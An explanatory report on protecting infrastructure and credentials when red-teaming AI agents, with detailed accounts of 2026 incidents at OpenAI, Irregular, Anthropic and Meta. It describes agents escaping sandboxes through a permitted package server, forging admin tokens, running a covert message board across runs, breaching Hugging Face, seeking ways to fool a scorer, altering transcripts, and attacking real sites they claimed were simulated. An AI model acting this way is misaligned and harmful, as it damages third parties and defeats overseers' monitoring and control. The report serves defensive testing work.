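# Protecting test infrastructure and real credentials when red teaming AI agents

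## How an agent test is built and what it can expose

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, open web pages, read files or send messages. The software returns the results so that the model can choose its next step. Red teaming an agent means attacking it to find out how it fails, or giving it something to attack to find out what it can do. Both kinds of test need machines, keys, network links and logs, which can cause harm whatever the result. For example, an agent could pass a test but email a stranger or leave a working password in a log file along the way.

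In a simple agent test, a tester checks whether an email assistant will obey instructions that a stranger has hidden in a message, an attack called prompt injection. The assistant can read and send mail, and it has a browser and a shell (a command line for running programs). The tester writes a message containing a hidden instruction, puts it in the inbox, tells the assistant to summarise the morning's mail, and watches what it does. The message is the payload, which is the hostile text, file or code in a test attack.

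The model and its tools make up the agent under test. Around them is the harness, the software and supporting systems that start, feed, limit, record and score an agent during a test. The word has a second common meaning: in the Bank of England's *Frontier AI* (2026), a harness is the set of tools, controls and data around a model in everyday work. Here it covers testing only. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security agency, uses it that way in *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), and counts monitoring and supporting infrastructure as part of the harness along with the program that runs the test. In the email test the parts are these:

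| Part | What it does | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Agent under test | Reads mail, browses, runs commands | The conversation so far, payload included |
| Harness program | Starts the run, calls the model, passes on commands, enforces limits | The key to the model provider's service |
| Sandbox | Isolates the agent's code while it runs | Task files, and anything the tester left there |
| Tool servers | Carry out the mail and browser actions | The mailbox login, browser cookies |
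| Shared services | Supply software packages or web pages to many runs | A link to the internet, sometimes one credential for everybody |
| Scorer | Decides whether the attack worked | The expected answers, the agent's output |
| Log store | Keeps the record of each run | Everything the agent read, wrote and did |
| Tester's machine | Runs the harness and displays the logs | The tester's own accounts, code and cloud logins |

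### Following one request

The harness needs a real credential as soon as a run begins. A credential is a key, token, password or cookie that gives its holder access to a system. Here it is the key to the model, which usually runs on its maker's servers and costs money with each call. Many testers use Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The set-up instructions for Inspect Evals' *SandboxBench*, one of the tests that run on Inspect, allow testers to keep the key in a plain text file in the working directory, which is harmless as long as the agent cannot read that directory.

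The harness sends the model the tester's request and a list of tools. The model replies with a command, such as one to list the new messages. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (2025) describes a setup in which Inspect stays outside the sandbox and sends commands into it as the model requests them, so nothing inside the sandbox needs the model key.

Some agents don't fit this arrangement because they are complete programs that make their own calls to a model, so the tester has to put the whole program inside the sandbox. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes a trial with one of them, the open-source agent OpenClaw. The researchers gave it dummy keys and connected it to the real models through a proxy, a server that passes requests on. (A component that adds the real credential to an approved request, so that the agent never holds it,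 is called a credential broker.) They told OpenClaw to find out all it could about its situation, and it worked out AISI's name, an employee's full name and the cloud provider. It also pieced together a history of the institute's research from a list of over a thousand model names. None of these details is a key, but many of AISI's tests need outside services, and an agent could include such details in a request to one of them, either because of an injected instruction or through its own reasoning.

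Suppose the command needs a software package that the sandbox lacks. Fetching it requires egress, which is network traffic leaving the test environment. A careful tester uses a default-deny rule, which blocks all traffic except to destinations on an allowlist, and adds the package server to that list. The server has its own internet connection for getting packages, so it provides an indirect route, a path out through another system that the sandbox is allowed to reach. OpenAI's 2026 incident report describes research containers set up this way. Each run had its own container, but many runs used the same credential for the package server.

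The mail and browser tools may run outside the sandbox. According to *Sandboxing*, part of AISI's Inspect documentation, the code for tools, agents and scorers runs in the main process on the tester's side, and only the work this code sends to the sandbox runs inside it. Inspect's web search will therefore still work if a tester cuts the container off from every network. In the email test, the shell would be offline, but the mail tool, running on the laptop, could still deliver to any address.

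The harness then returns the tool's output to the model. This is also egress, because the model's provider receives whatever the agent reads. The scorer checks whether the assistant obeyed the hidden instruction, and the log store keeps the transcript, which records what the agent read, wrote and did in one run.

### Isolation and credentials

A container is an isolated environment for running programs that shares the host machine's operating-system kernel, the core program that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. Containers start fast and use few computing resources, but a flaw in the shared kernel or a careless setting can give code inside the container access to the host. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, so code that takes over that kernel still has to break out of the virtual machine to reach the host. AISI offers containers for getting started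 and full virtual machines for high-risk tests. It also warns Inspect users not to rely on an unprivileged account inside a container, because a capable model may gain full control there. For SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether agents can break out, AISI puts each container inside a hardened virtual machine.

Isolating a sandbox from the host does not restrict its network access, so AISI's protocol grades the two separately, with limits on tools as a third scale. Perplexity, an AI search company, had nine leading models attack a microVM sandbox. The Daily AI in Testing Briefing's *Isolating, Automating, Observing, and Evaluating Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that no model escaped to the host, but in 11 of 54 runs the model got around the network restrictions. Perplexity then tightened the checks at the network gateway. These figures are second-hand, but the pattern is believable. A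 model can bypass an allowlist if the system doesn't reliably check where each request is really going.

Credentials differ mainly in what they give access to and how long they last. An API key identifies an account to an online service and often works until somebody cancels it. An access token usually expires sooner and may cover only a few actions, although a refresh token can be used to obtain new ones. A browser cookie keeps a user logged in and may carry all of that user's rights. Losing the tester's own cookie is therefore much more serious than losing a short-lived token for one test mailbox.

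Many tests need no real credential beyond the model's API key. Promptfoo, which makes a red-teaming tool, recommends in its guide *How to Red Team Coding Agents* that testers plant fake secrets, which they can later look for in files, logs and messages. A canary credential is a fake that gives no useful access and alerts its owner when anyone uses it.

### What goes wrong, and why

A test can make a real credential readable to the agent. For example, if the tester shares their laptop's working directory with the sandbox, the file containing the model key is shared too. This is a failure even if the key is never misused, because a single successful injection is enough to steal it.

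A test attack can reach an outsider. For example, the assistant might follow the payload's instructions and forward the inbox to a real person's address. Logs can also store secrets, because the transcript records whatever a command prints, including passwords, and may remain for years after the sandbox is gone.

Hostile content can also run on the tester's own machine. AISI's changelog for Inspect includes a fix for this kind of fault, so that recomputing, editing or recovering a log no longer imports files named in it. AISI also points out that an agent that can write to a shared folder on the host could change the settings for later runs and give them more privileges than the tester intended. Inspect blocks writable host folders in its Docker sandboxes unless the tester overrides this.

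The same leak can need quite different repairs depending on its cause, so the causes need separate treatment. Configuration mistakes are perhaps the easiest to make. When a tester gives Inspect no Docker settings file, Inspect generates one that turns off the container's network. If the tester supplies a file, even just to raise a memory limit, it replaces the generated one entirely. Docker's default network allows outbound internet access, so the tester's file puts the agent online unless it also disables the network. A misconfiguration was also behind the 2026 incidents in which tests by the evaluation firm Irregular had a live connection when they should have been offline, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and OpenAI both report.

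A planted payload can cause a real leak even when the test works as intended. In the email test, the attack should succeed if the assistant is weak, and if the forwarding address is real, that success leaks data. Promptfoo recommends directing such traffic to a trap endpoint that the testers control. It also recommends a fresh copy of the workspace for every run, since a canary or altered file left over from one run can turn up in the next and make the result hard to interpret.

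Agents can also go beyond their task. In July 2026, during an internal hacking test, OpenAI's agents exploited a flaw in the package server, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions in a test by AISI, which had deliberately given the model internet access.

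If an agent prints a key during a test, testers need evidence to tell whether the key was somewhere the sandbox should have closed off or the agent went past a limit it could see. Promptfoo advises testers to write down in advance which directories, variables and destinations the agent may use, and to collect command records, file changes and canaries. It gives less weight to a verdict based only on another model's reading of the agent's final answer.

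### Why testers accept the risk

Commercial models run behind classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests. OpenAI deliberately leaves these off when it tests hacking ability, to estimate the most a model can do. With the classifiers on, a low score might mean only that they work. Anthropic also leaves them off, though the models in its reported incidents kept their safety training and lacked only classifiers and monitoring. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what the models did in those incidents. The same model can therefore be more dangerous in the laboratory than in a customer's hands, and containment has to make up for the missing safeguards.

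Designers of hacking tests include lifelike details to learn how a model would perform against real systems, but this realism also leaves the model with few clues about whether it is still inside the exercise. AISI needs services it does not control to test how agents deal with hostile web content, or to have them read documentation and work with code repositories. AISI thinks stripping the environment bare may not help, because an empty environment can itself signal a test, and an agent that recognises a test may behave differently or deliberately underperform.

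This argument is fair for browsing and hacking tests but much weaker for the email assistant. A fake mail server that accepts every message and delivers none would look the same to the assistant as a real one, at least until the test depends on a reply.

### The same faults in ordinary agents

Agents often have these weaknesses before the test begins. *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, published on 30 July 2026 by the AI Red Team at the chip maker NVIDIA, describes six months of attacks on agents ranging from simple coding tools to always-on assistants. The agents the team could exploit typically had the same faults: no proper control over who could use the agent, tools that let it run arbitrary code, no egress controls, and secrets in plain text. NVIDIA doesn't say how many agents the team attacked, so the paper doesn't show how common these faults are. NVIDIA also makes one of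 the sandboxes it recommends.

Several agents held individual users' credentials but answered any authorised user on the internal network. Anyone who could talk to such an agent could misuse those credentials, and the red team could often collect them and use them elsewhere.

Some of the plaintext secrets came from following the conventional advice to pass keys to programs through environment variables, which are held in memory and keep the keys off the disk. This is reasonable when only the owner's code runs there, but an agent with a shell shares the environment and can print the variables. The team also found tokens in code repositories, configuration files and command histories.

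Without egress controls, an attacker can open a direct connection to the agent's machine and work there by hand. Where the owners had enforced tight controls, NVIDIA's testers had to do everything through the agent and restart sessions when it began to refuse, which made their attacks slower and less reliable. The testers still extracted secrets, because the agent could read the keys and was persuaded to repeat them in the chat, which no network rule covered.

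The defence the testers encountered most often was an instruction telling the model to avoid risky behaviour, sometimes with a second model checking inputs or outputs. They regularly got past both. They instead recommend controls that the model cannot influence: default-deny egress at every boundary the agent touches, a secrets manager that releases a key only to the process that needs it, and, for tasks that require a credential, a short-lived token that the owner revokes as soon as the task ends.

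## OpenAI's internal tests and the breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI's research environment already had egress controls of the kind NVIDIA recommends when agents broke out of it in July 2026. The agents had no direct internet connection, and the network controls blocked one agent that tried to open a connection. The agents got out through a server that those controls allowed them to use.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, the agent is directed to a software flaw and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, two models took part. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is also on sale to the public. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model of similar size that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI never intended to release it.

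### One container per run, one server for all

OpenAI's research service gave each training or evaluation run its own container. The network rules were outside the container and varied with the task. Some runs were supposed to have no internet access, while others could read web pages through WebCache, a service that fetched them under central rules.

Containers could also reach Artifactory, a JFrog package server that OpenAI ran on its own machines. Artifactory kept copies of packages and fetched missing ones from public registries, so no container had to contact a registry itself. This arrangement is sensible because it gives the tester one exit to watch instead of many.

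A package server is a safe route to the internet only if it fetches nothing but packages. Artifactory had server-side request forgery flaws, which let agents choose where the server sent requests. A firewall can't easily catch these requests because they come from a server that is allowed to access the internet.

Artifactory also connected the runs to one another. In their outside review of the incident, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, note that Artifactory does not keep its users' activity separate. Agents in separate sandboxes could therefore see what others had fetched, and the permissions they needed to install packages also let them leave text on the server. A cache also records what its users request, so even a user with read-only access may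 leave something for others to find.

Many runs logged in to Artifactory with the same credential, so they looked like the same user. That made it harder to tell which model was behind each network action, which OpenAI had wanted its controls to show. In May the agents did not need to exploit a flaw to exchange messages, because the credential OpenAI had given them for installing packages also let them write files.

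### Warning signs from May to July

The first signs came from training runs unrelated to hacking. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that linked to files on Google Drive, which it couldn't open because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried and failed to make Artifactory fetch the files, but left a file on the server. OpenAI's timeline dates the first such file to 20 April. On 12 May another agent, which lacked a protein database file, left a note asking whether any other agent had it. Others found the notes and added their own, and by 26 May agents were using Artifactory to reach the open internet.

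WebCache had a fault too. It was meant to let agents read web pages, but it also passed on requests that changed things on other people's sites. On 26 May, more than six weeks before the breach, agents in a separate project used it to reach Hugging Face, logged in with six user tokens that were exposed on the internet, and set up a relay there for further requests.

An internal team noticed an agent using the message board, and some of the forbidden internet access, at around the same time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, describes this as OpenAI watching models escape and letting the evaluation run. OpenAI's account differs slightly in that the May activity came from training runs, and the team that saw it was not the team that later had to decide about ExploitGym. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered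 an earlier response.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over Artifactory. An old function for renewing tokens accepted a forged token, which let the agents turn the shared credential into an administrator credential. They then installed their own plugins and could run commands on the server.

The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something was probing its research network for open services. Responders traced the activity to the ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to get further into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

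OpenAI does not explain this advice. One plausible reason is that people expect a hacking test to produce hacking, so an alert traced to one seems to have an innocent explanation. Anyone running these tests could make the same mistake. The question on 27 June should have been whether the agents were attacking their assigned target, and they plainly weren't.

The run went on for another week, until the agents' traffic brought Artifactory down late on 4 July. On 5 July responders found an unauthorised administrator account and the plugins. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Over 5 and 6 July OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions, limited the kinds of request agents could make, and brought a fresh server online. It also reported the flaw to JFrog.

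Replacing the server erased the message board as a side effect. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the outage did not know about the board or its significance. A team had seen the board in late May, and the 27 June responders had also identified it, both before OpenAI restarted the tests.

The tests resumed on 7 July. The earliest run in Wijk and colleagues' data began at about 21:00 UTC, and agents reached the public internet again at 00:06.

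The repairs had fixed only the flaws that responders found. Without the shared credential, agents could no longer become administrators in the same way, and the rebuilt server blocked three early attempts to reach outside addresses. But it accepted some requests without a login, which let agents create folders and use the folder names as messages. A different flaw in the server then gave them internet access. The server was a complicated program with its own outside connection, and every sandbox could still reach it, so the agents had plenty of time to look for another flaw.

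### The breach

On 9 July two agents separately took control of the virtual machine that hosted their container. One of them tried to go online from there, but OpenAI's outbound controls blocked it, and it went through Artifactory instead.

Agents then took over outside systems to work from. A customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had put a related hacking test called CyberGym online without requiring a login, and the agents used it as a relay. They also used a leaked credential to store files in someone's account on another service. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) updated its first statement on the incident, counting four accounts on four outside services, two of which the agents only read from.

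On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset, all with write access, and posted them on the board. OpenAI's network rules limited who could reach these credentials until the package server failed, but the rules could not have protected them because Hugging Face's users had already exposed them.

The compromise of Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. Its dataset service uses machines called workers to process files that strangers upload. Flaws in the service let an uploaded file control what a worker read from its own disk, and a further flaw let the file control which commands the worker ran. The workers also held credentials that gave far more access than their job required. Within 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one worker to having administrator-level access on several clusters (groups of machines managed together). They ran code on 41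 production workers in all, obtained production credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

Wijk and colleagues give the best evidence of the attack's scale. About 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The research model accounted for roughly 95% of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the great majority never took part. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, over 90% joined. The researchers traced 100 random messages back to the agents that wrote them to check their coverage, and they estimate that their transcripts include the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity.

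Giving each run its own container should limit the damage from one failure, but the shared board removed that limit. When an agent discovered a flaw or a credential, hundreds of others could use it, and an agent running short of budget could pass its notes to one with more left.

OpenAI's monitoring did not stop the attack. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped abruptly at about 01:30 on 12 July, and the researchers do not know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer asking whether its own data were affected.

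The alert that led OpenAI to its agents came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. It was about OpenAI's own network, where agents were again attacking Artifactory and the machines around it. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud secrets store, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and took control of a machine hosting Artifactory.

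On 20 July OpenAI connected this activity to Hugging Face and blocked all ExploitGym runs. It also cut off egress from the research containers and removed Artifactory from that environment. By 23 July staff had reported that all workloads from the research model's family were shut down, but on 29 July OpenAI found one more version still running.

### What earlier runs left behind

A server that issues access tokens signs them with a secret key so that it can later verify them. On 13 July agents stole the key that Artifactory used for administrator tokens. On 19 July agents in a separate test run, powered by a different internal model, found the stolen key material in a part of the package cache that anyone could read without logging in. The same part also held the means to decrypt the key and ready-made code for forging tokens. The agents made a new administrator token, and Artifactory accepted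 it.

The first group didn't need to leave a hidden program running, and the second didn't need to break in. Deleting the unauthorised accounts would have achieved little, because anyone with the key could create more. OpenAI would have had to replace the key and wipe the cache.

It had replaced the server on 6 July, which cleared out everything from May and June. It did not do so again after 13 July because it did not yet know about the second compromise. Testers need to clean shared storage routinely between runs, because cleaning it only after an incident depends on noticing the incident.

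Some of what the agents left behind was more dangerous than stored text. From 9 July, agents replaced a trusted CyberGym image in the cache with one of their own. An image is a ready-made file from which the system builds containers, so any later test that requested this one could have started the agents' code automatically. OpenAI found no evidence that this happened. The rebuilt server also issued anonymous access tokens that lasted a year, though the agents' later attempts that day to obtain administrator rights failed.

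The research agents that rebuilt the board on 8 July came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board and the internet route were open. OpenAI later found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply in one of the training runs behind that model. The model had probably learned to look for a place to leave messages, and wiping the existing messages could not undo that.

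### Tasks that no model had solved

ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly. These made up 22% of the test and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. If both figures count each task once, one of these tasks was more than forty times as likely to be discussed as one of the others.

This doesn't prove that hopelessness alone drove agents to the board, because an agent that solves its task stops working, while one that doesn't has more time to wander. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board when allowed more reasoning, and it had allowed some of them far more than its products offer. Both findings concern agents that keep working long after they have run out of sensible options.

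Some of the tasks were broken. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's developers that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. That is more than the 22% of tasks that no model had solved. The difference may be because OpenAI's scorer accepted a correct flag however the agent had obtained it, so a model could pass a broken task without using the intended flaw.

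The agents didn't know how the scorer worked. Within hours they had found a way to produce the flag for any task, and they could have passed by submitting it. But they had read the published ExploitGym paper, which led them to expect a check on how they got the flag. Many spent days looking for a way to fool this check, which OpenAI had never installed, and some altered parts of their own transcripts in the process. OpenAI's first statement described the attack on Hugging Face as a search for test solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the main aim was to learn how the scoring worked, which fits better because the agents could already produce the flags.

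OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first treated the breach mainly as a security problem, and later concluded that models had turned to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. The easiest lesson for a tester to apply is to check before the run that the tasks can be done, and to give the agent an acceptable way to report any that can't. OpenAI's plan of action covers infrastructure and training at length, but it has no step for finding and removing impossible tasks from a test.

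### Which remedy answers which fault

OpenAI's infrastructure changes match the faults fairly closely:

| Fault | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Getting around one set of network controls was enough to reach the internet | Two independent network layers, one at the sandbox and one across the cluster |
| Agents escaped from containers to the machines beneath them | Sandboxes based on virtual machines for high-risk or untrusted code |
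| A permitted server offered a way out and a channel between runs | Shared services isolated, restricted or replaced; Artifactory removed from the research containers |
| Many runs used one credential | Shared credential removed from new workloads on 5 and 6 July |
| Agents with stolen cloud credentials opened new connections to the internet | Controls that stop a workload from changing its own network boundary |
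| OpenAI missed the breach of Hugging Face while it was under way | More sensors on host machines, tripwires, and monitoring of the models' reasoning |
| Tests ran for hours after the 19 July alert | Tools to halt tests by type of workload, agent or task |
| On-call staff let a compromised run continue | A 30-minute rule for pausing |
| Warnings from May and June did not reach the right leaders | Set triggers for escalation and clear authority to stop a test |

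Removing Artifactory does the most to block the route the agents took in July. Stronger sandboxes would have made it harder to take over the host machines, but agents could reach Artifactory from inside an ordinary container, so a microVM with the same connection would have had the same weakness. Similarly, if both network layers trust the same server, an agent could get past both by exploiting a flaw in that server.

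OpenAI seems to recognise this, since its new rules forbid high-risk workloads from reaching the internet directly or through another system, except through a cached web service for tasks that need one. The details of that exception are important because of what agents did through WebCache in May. Stored copies of web pages are fairly safe, but a service that fetches live pages is again an internet-connected server that takes requests from agents. OpenAI permits live fetching for other research workloads case by case.

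OpenAI says only that its tripwires are deception-based. A canary credential is the simplest example. One left in the package cache might have raised an alarm when agents began collecting keys there, without anyone having to interpret network traffic.

OpenAI monitors the models' written reasoning and actions and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of spotting something worrying. If the teams on call can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds.

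The rule as OpenAI describes it covers alarms from the reasoning monitors, but the alert during the run of 27 June came from a network tool. If the rule had covered that alert, the run should have stopped, because the responders knew the alarm was real. OpenAI plans to include security signals in its wider escalation triggers, which would cover such alerts if staff treat traffic from a hacking test as a possible incident.

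OpenAI also says that its current reasoning monitor would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. It made this judgement after it had studied the incident in detail and, for its review, used hindsight to improve its monitors' ability to find this sort of behaviour. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate, and the outside researchers did not examine the claim. Even if the claim is right, a page helps only if somebody acts on it, and nobody stopped the run in June.

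Another of OpenAI's retrospective results may be more useful to ordinary testers. In preliminary experiments with ExploitGym, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure outside the task when OpenAI used the instructions and surrounding software from its commercial products. Telling an agent to stay within bounds need not stop it from attacking its assigned target, so a tester could keep such instructions in a hacking test. OpenAI doesn't report how these instructions affect scores, and the NVIDIA team's experience is a reason not to rely on them alone.

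In August, OpenAI had a goal of monitoring all internal uses of its models that involve tools. By 18 November it was doing so, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

### The outside review

OpenAI is the only source for most of what happened inside its network. METR and Redwood Research worked under terms that kept them from seeing much of it. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI first offered two days, then invited them back twice to fill gaps they had pointed out. They took no fee, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

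Their questions covered the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts they read date from 7 July or later. The warning signs in May, the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, and the remedies were out of scope. They could not run the research model, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. There was far too much material to read by hand, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although that model had taken part in the attack. They warn that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was analysing.

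According to Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the main complaints about the two reports include the short visit, the narrow scope, and the question of why OpenAI had not shut the test down sooner. Patel (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, considers the later takeover of part of OpenAI more worrying than the breach the researchers studied. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, thinks OpenAI's own report does little to fill the gap because it contains almost none of the models' or staff's reasoning. The decision of 27 June therefore remains unexplained.

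One reader went further in the comments on the review's copy on the forum LessWrong, titled *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*. The reader argued that nobody should call the review independent, since OpenAI could redact the text and decides whether the researchers get access next time, but praised the researchers' work and blamed OpenAI for the terms. Another reader pointed out that OpenAI had at least let the researchers return twice.

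Wijk and colleagues write that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this affected some of their choices in drafting and in negotiating redactions. They still stand by their conclusions, say that OpenAI removed nothing important to them except where the text notes it, and think the exercise sets an excellent precedent.

The investigation did not meet METR's own conditions for a full inquiry. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists these conditions, which include running every model involved, seeing complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data. The researchers spoke to nine OpenAI staff in some depth and received mostly complete transcripts. They had no access to the main model, and their remit did not cover how its behaviour arose in training.

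## Irregular's isolated tests that were connected to the internet

Before developers release new AI models, the company Irregular measures how well the models can hack. In tests that Irregular built, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had a live internet connection all along, although the testers had told them they had none. Unlike the OpenAI agents that had to exploit a package server to leave their sandbox, these models were connected from the start.

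For a typical job, Irregular runs thousands of simulations within 48 to 72 hours, on the model awaiting release and at least one other for comparison. The tests at issue were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model receives a fictional scenario and must break into a machine to retrieve a hidden string. Irregular built the environments, but in Anthropic's tests it was Anthropic that told the model, in its prompt, that there was no internet.

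Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg in November that the company had not configured the tests' isolation controls, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*. Both explanations could be true. Irregular deliberately gives some tests internet access because real attackers use the internet, so a lab and its evaluator can easily expect different kinds of test.

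### A fictional company with a real website

OpenAI published its account on 4 August 2026, six days after Irregular told it about the problem. The name of the fictional target in one test was also a real domain. The model found the real website, mistook it for part of the exercise and broke in through a basic security flaw. It also found credentials and used them to operate the site. When OpenAI published its account, Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's own data, but its audit was still running.

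OpenAI doesn't name the model. CyberScoop lists GPT-5.6 Sol among the models in Irregular's tests, but OpenAI names Sol only in its account of separate tests by AISI.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, posted on 14 August, explains how the names matched. The test measured whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company steal data from a live production database. Irregular's engineers made up a company name. They normally check that such names don't belong to anyone, but the check missed the real domain, which was little known.

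The models' instructions gave the target's name and its internal addresses. Most runs stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful, models targeted the public domain instead, usually hundreds of turns in. The site at that domain lacked several common protections, and Irregular says most leading models found it easy to exploit. One model also strayed to another site with a similar name, where somebody had posted credentials publicly.

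Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same kind of accidental target in four runs of an Anthropic test. Anthropic confirmed in July that the model had extracted credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of live data in a production database during these runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, shows further damage. In the most aggressive run, the model spent about 1,800 actions on its intended target before it found the real company. It then downloaded every user's email address, copied chat histories and deleted a user account. It stopped only when the site no longer responded.

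Opus 4.7 found accounts that earlier intruders had created on the site, with names such as "ctf@example.com". Anthropic suspects these intruders were other AI agents. Irregular confirms that models from several of its customers targeted the domain.

### Anthropic's other incidents, and Meta's

The best-known incident began with a document in a fictional company's network that instructed new developers to install a Python package that did not exist on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. Claude Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the fictional company to install it. The model spent most of the session trying to open a PyPI account, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number.

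The press figure of 15 machines is also correct, but Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security vendors that install new packages in sandboxes to check them for malware, not to ordinary users. One vendor's scanner leaked a working credential while installing the package, and the model used it to enter that vendor's live database. The scanner had the same fault as a badly built agent test, because the code it was testing could read a real key. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour. Anthropic first gave the time as about 90 minutes in its September text and corrected it the next day.

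In another run, the environment automatically shut down an internal research model's target machine after 24 hours. The model scanned roughly 9,000 targets looking for it. It concluded that neighbouring machines belonged to other contestants, tried to break into several and succeeded with one. It later stopped when it recognised a real company's name.

The fourth incident happened in January 2026 but became known only in August, because Anthropic's first search had missed the transcripts. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut itself off from its target by giving the target an address that another machine already had. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's harness made the command fail, and seven later attempts also failed. The model then took over a third party's machine using a password it found on it, and read one person's private information.

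Meta's case is much less clear. According to Cyber Daily's *O for a muse of fire* (2026), Meta said that Muse Spark 1.1 exploited a security flaw in a third-party service in much the same way as the other companies' models. Irregular told Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, that the three labs' cases came from exactly the same fault in the test environment. The mistaken company name is therefore a likely cause in Meta's case too, but Meta's statement doesn't confirm it.

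### Telling an agent that it is offline

If a test has no internet connection, every machine that answers must belong to the exercise. So if the tester says the test is offline and the agent believes it, the agent has reason to treat a real company's server as part of the exercise. Suppose the agent is 99% sure the tester is right. For its confidence to drop to 50%, it would need evidence 99 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, and such evidence is scarce in a realistic hacking test.

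Early on, Mythos 5 noted that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and unacceptable. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because it didn't recognise the genuine organisations vouching for the security of its connections, and partly because the systems' clocks gave the year as 2026. When the vendors' scanners installed the package, Mythos 5 took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

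Training may have made this worse. Anthropic trains its models largely in simulated environments and suspects that, when unsure, they tend to assume they are in a simulation. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement-learning episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest actions by claiming that a website was fake. The websites in those episodes were fake, but a model can carry the same habit into a test that involves real ones.

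False beliefs in the transcript can also mislead the people or programs checking it. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, a second model that reviews transcripts after a run, on the PyPI incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of actions when the transcript included the model's reasoning, but about half when researchers removed the reasoning and left the commands and results. The monitor had apparently accepted the model's claim that nothing was real.

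Testers can avoid much of this by giving the agent a rule about its targets as well as a description of the network. An instruction to attack only the listed machines, and to stop and report if any other machine responds, remains correct even if the network is misconfigured. Anthropic's prompts set no limits on where to look for the flag, and the company thinks clear limits would probably have kept Claude off the internet. Testers should tell the agent it is offline only after an automated check before the test has confirmed that it is.

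### What the models' reasoning shows about their beliefs

In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated, and judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. In September, the company said it should not have made such strong claims based only on the models' stated beliefs. The new analysis gives good reasons for the change, at least for Mythos 5.

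Anthropic's researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result from the run separately and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies judged that 79% of the results did. During the run, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. It could recognise the signs of a real system, but rarely did so once it had started the attack.

The researchers then replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. When they added stronger signs of a real network just before the model committed to the PyPI plan, the share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead about 45% of the time, roughly as often as before. This is the most telling result in the analysis, because if the model's decision had depended on whether it believed the target was real, how often it went ahead should have changed.

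When a line in the output explicitly stated that the machine was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. The model therefore did respond to the difference between real and simulated targets, but it needed far more evidence to stop than to continue.

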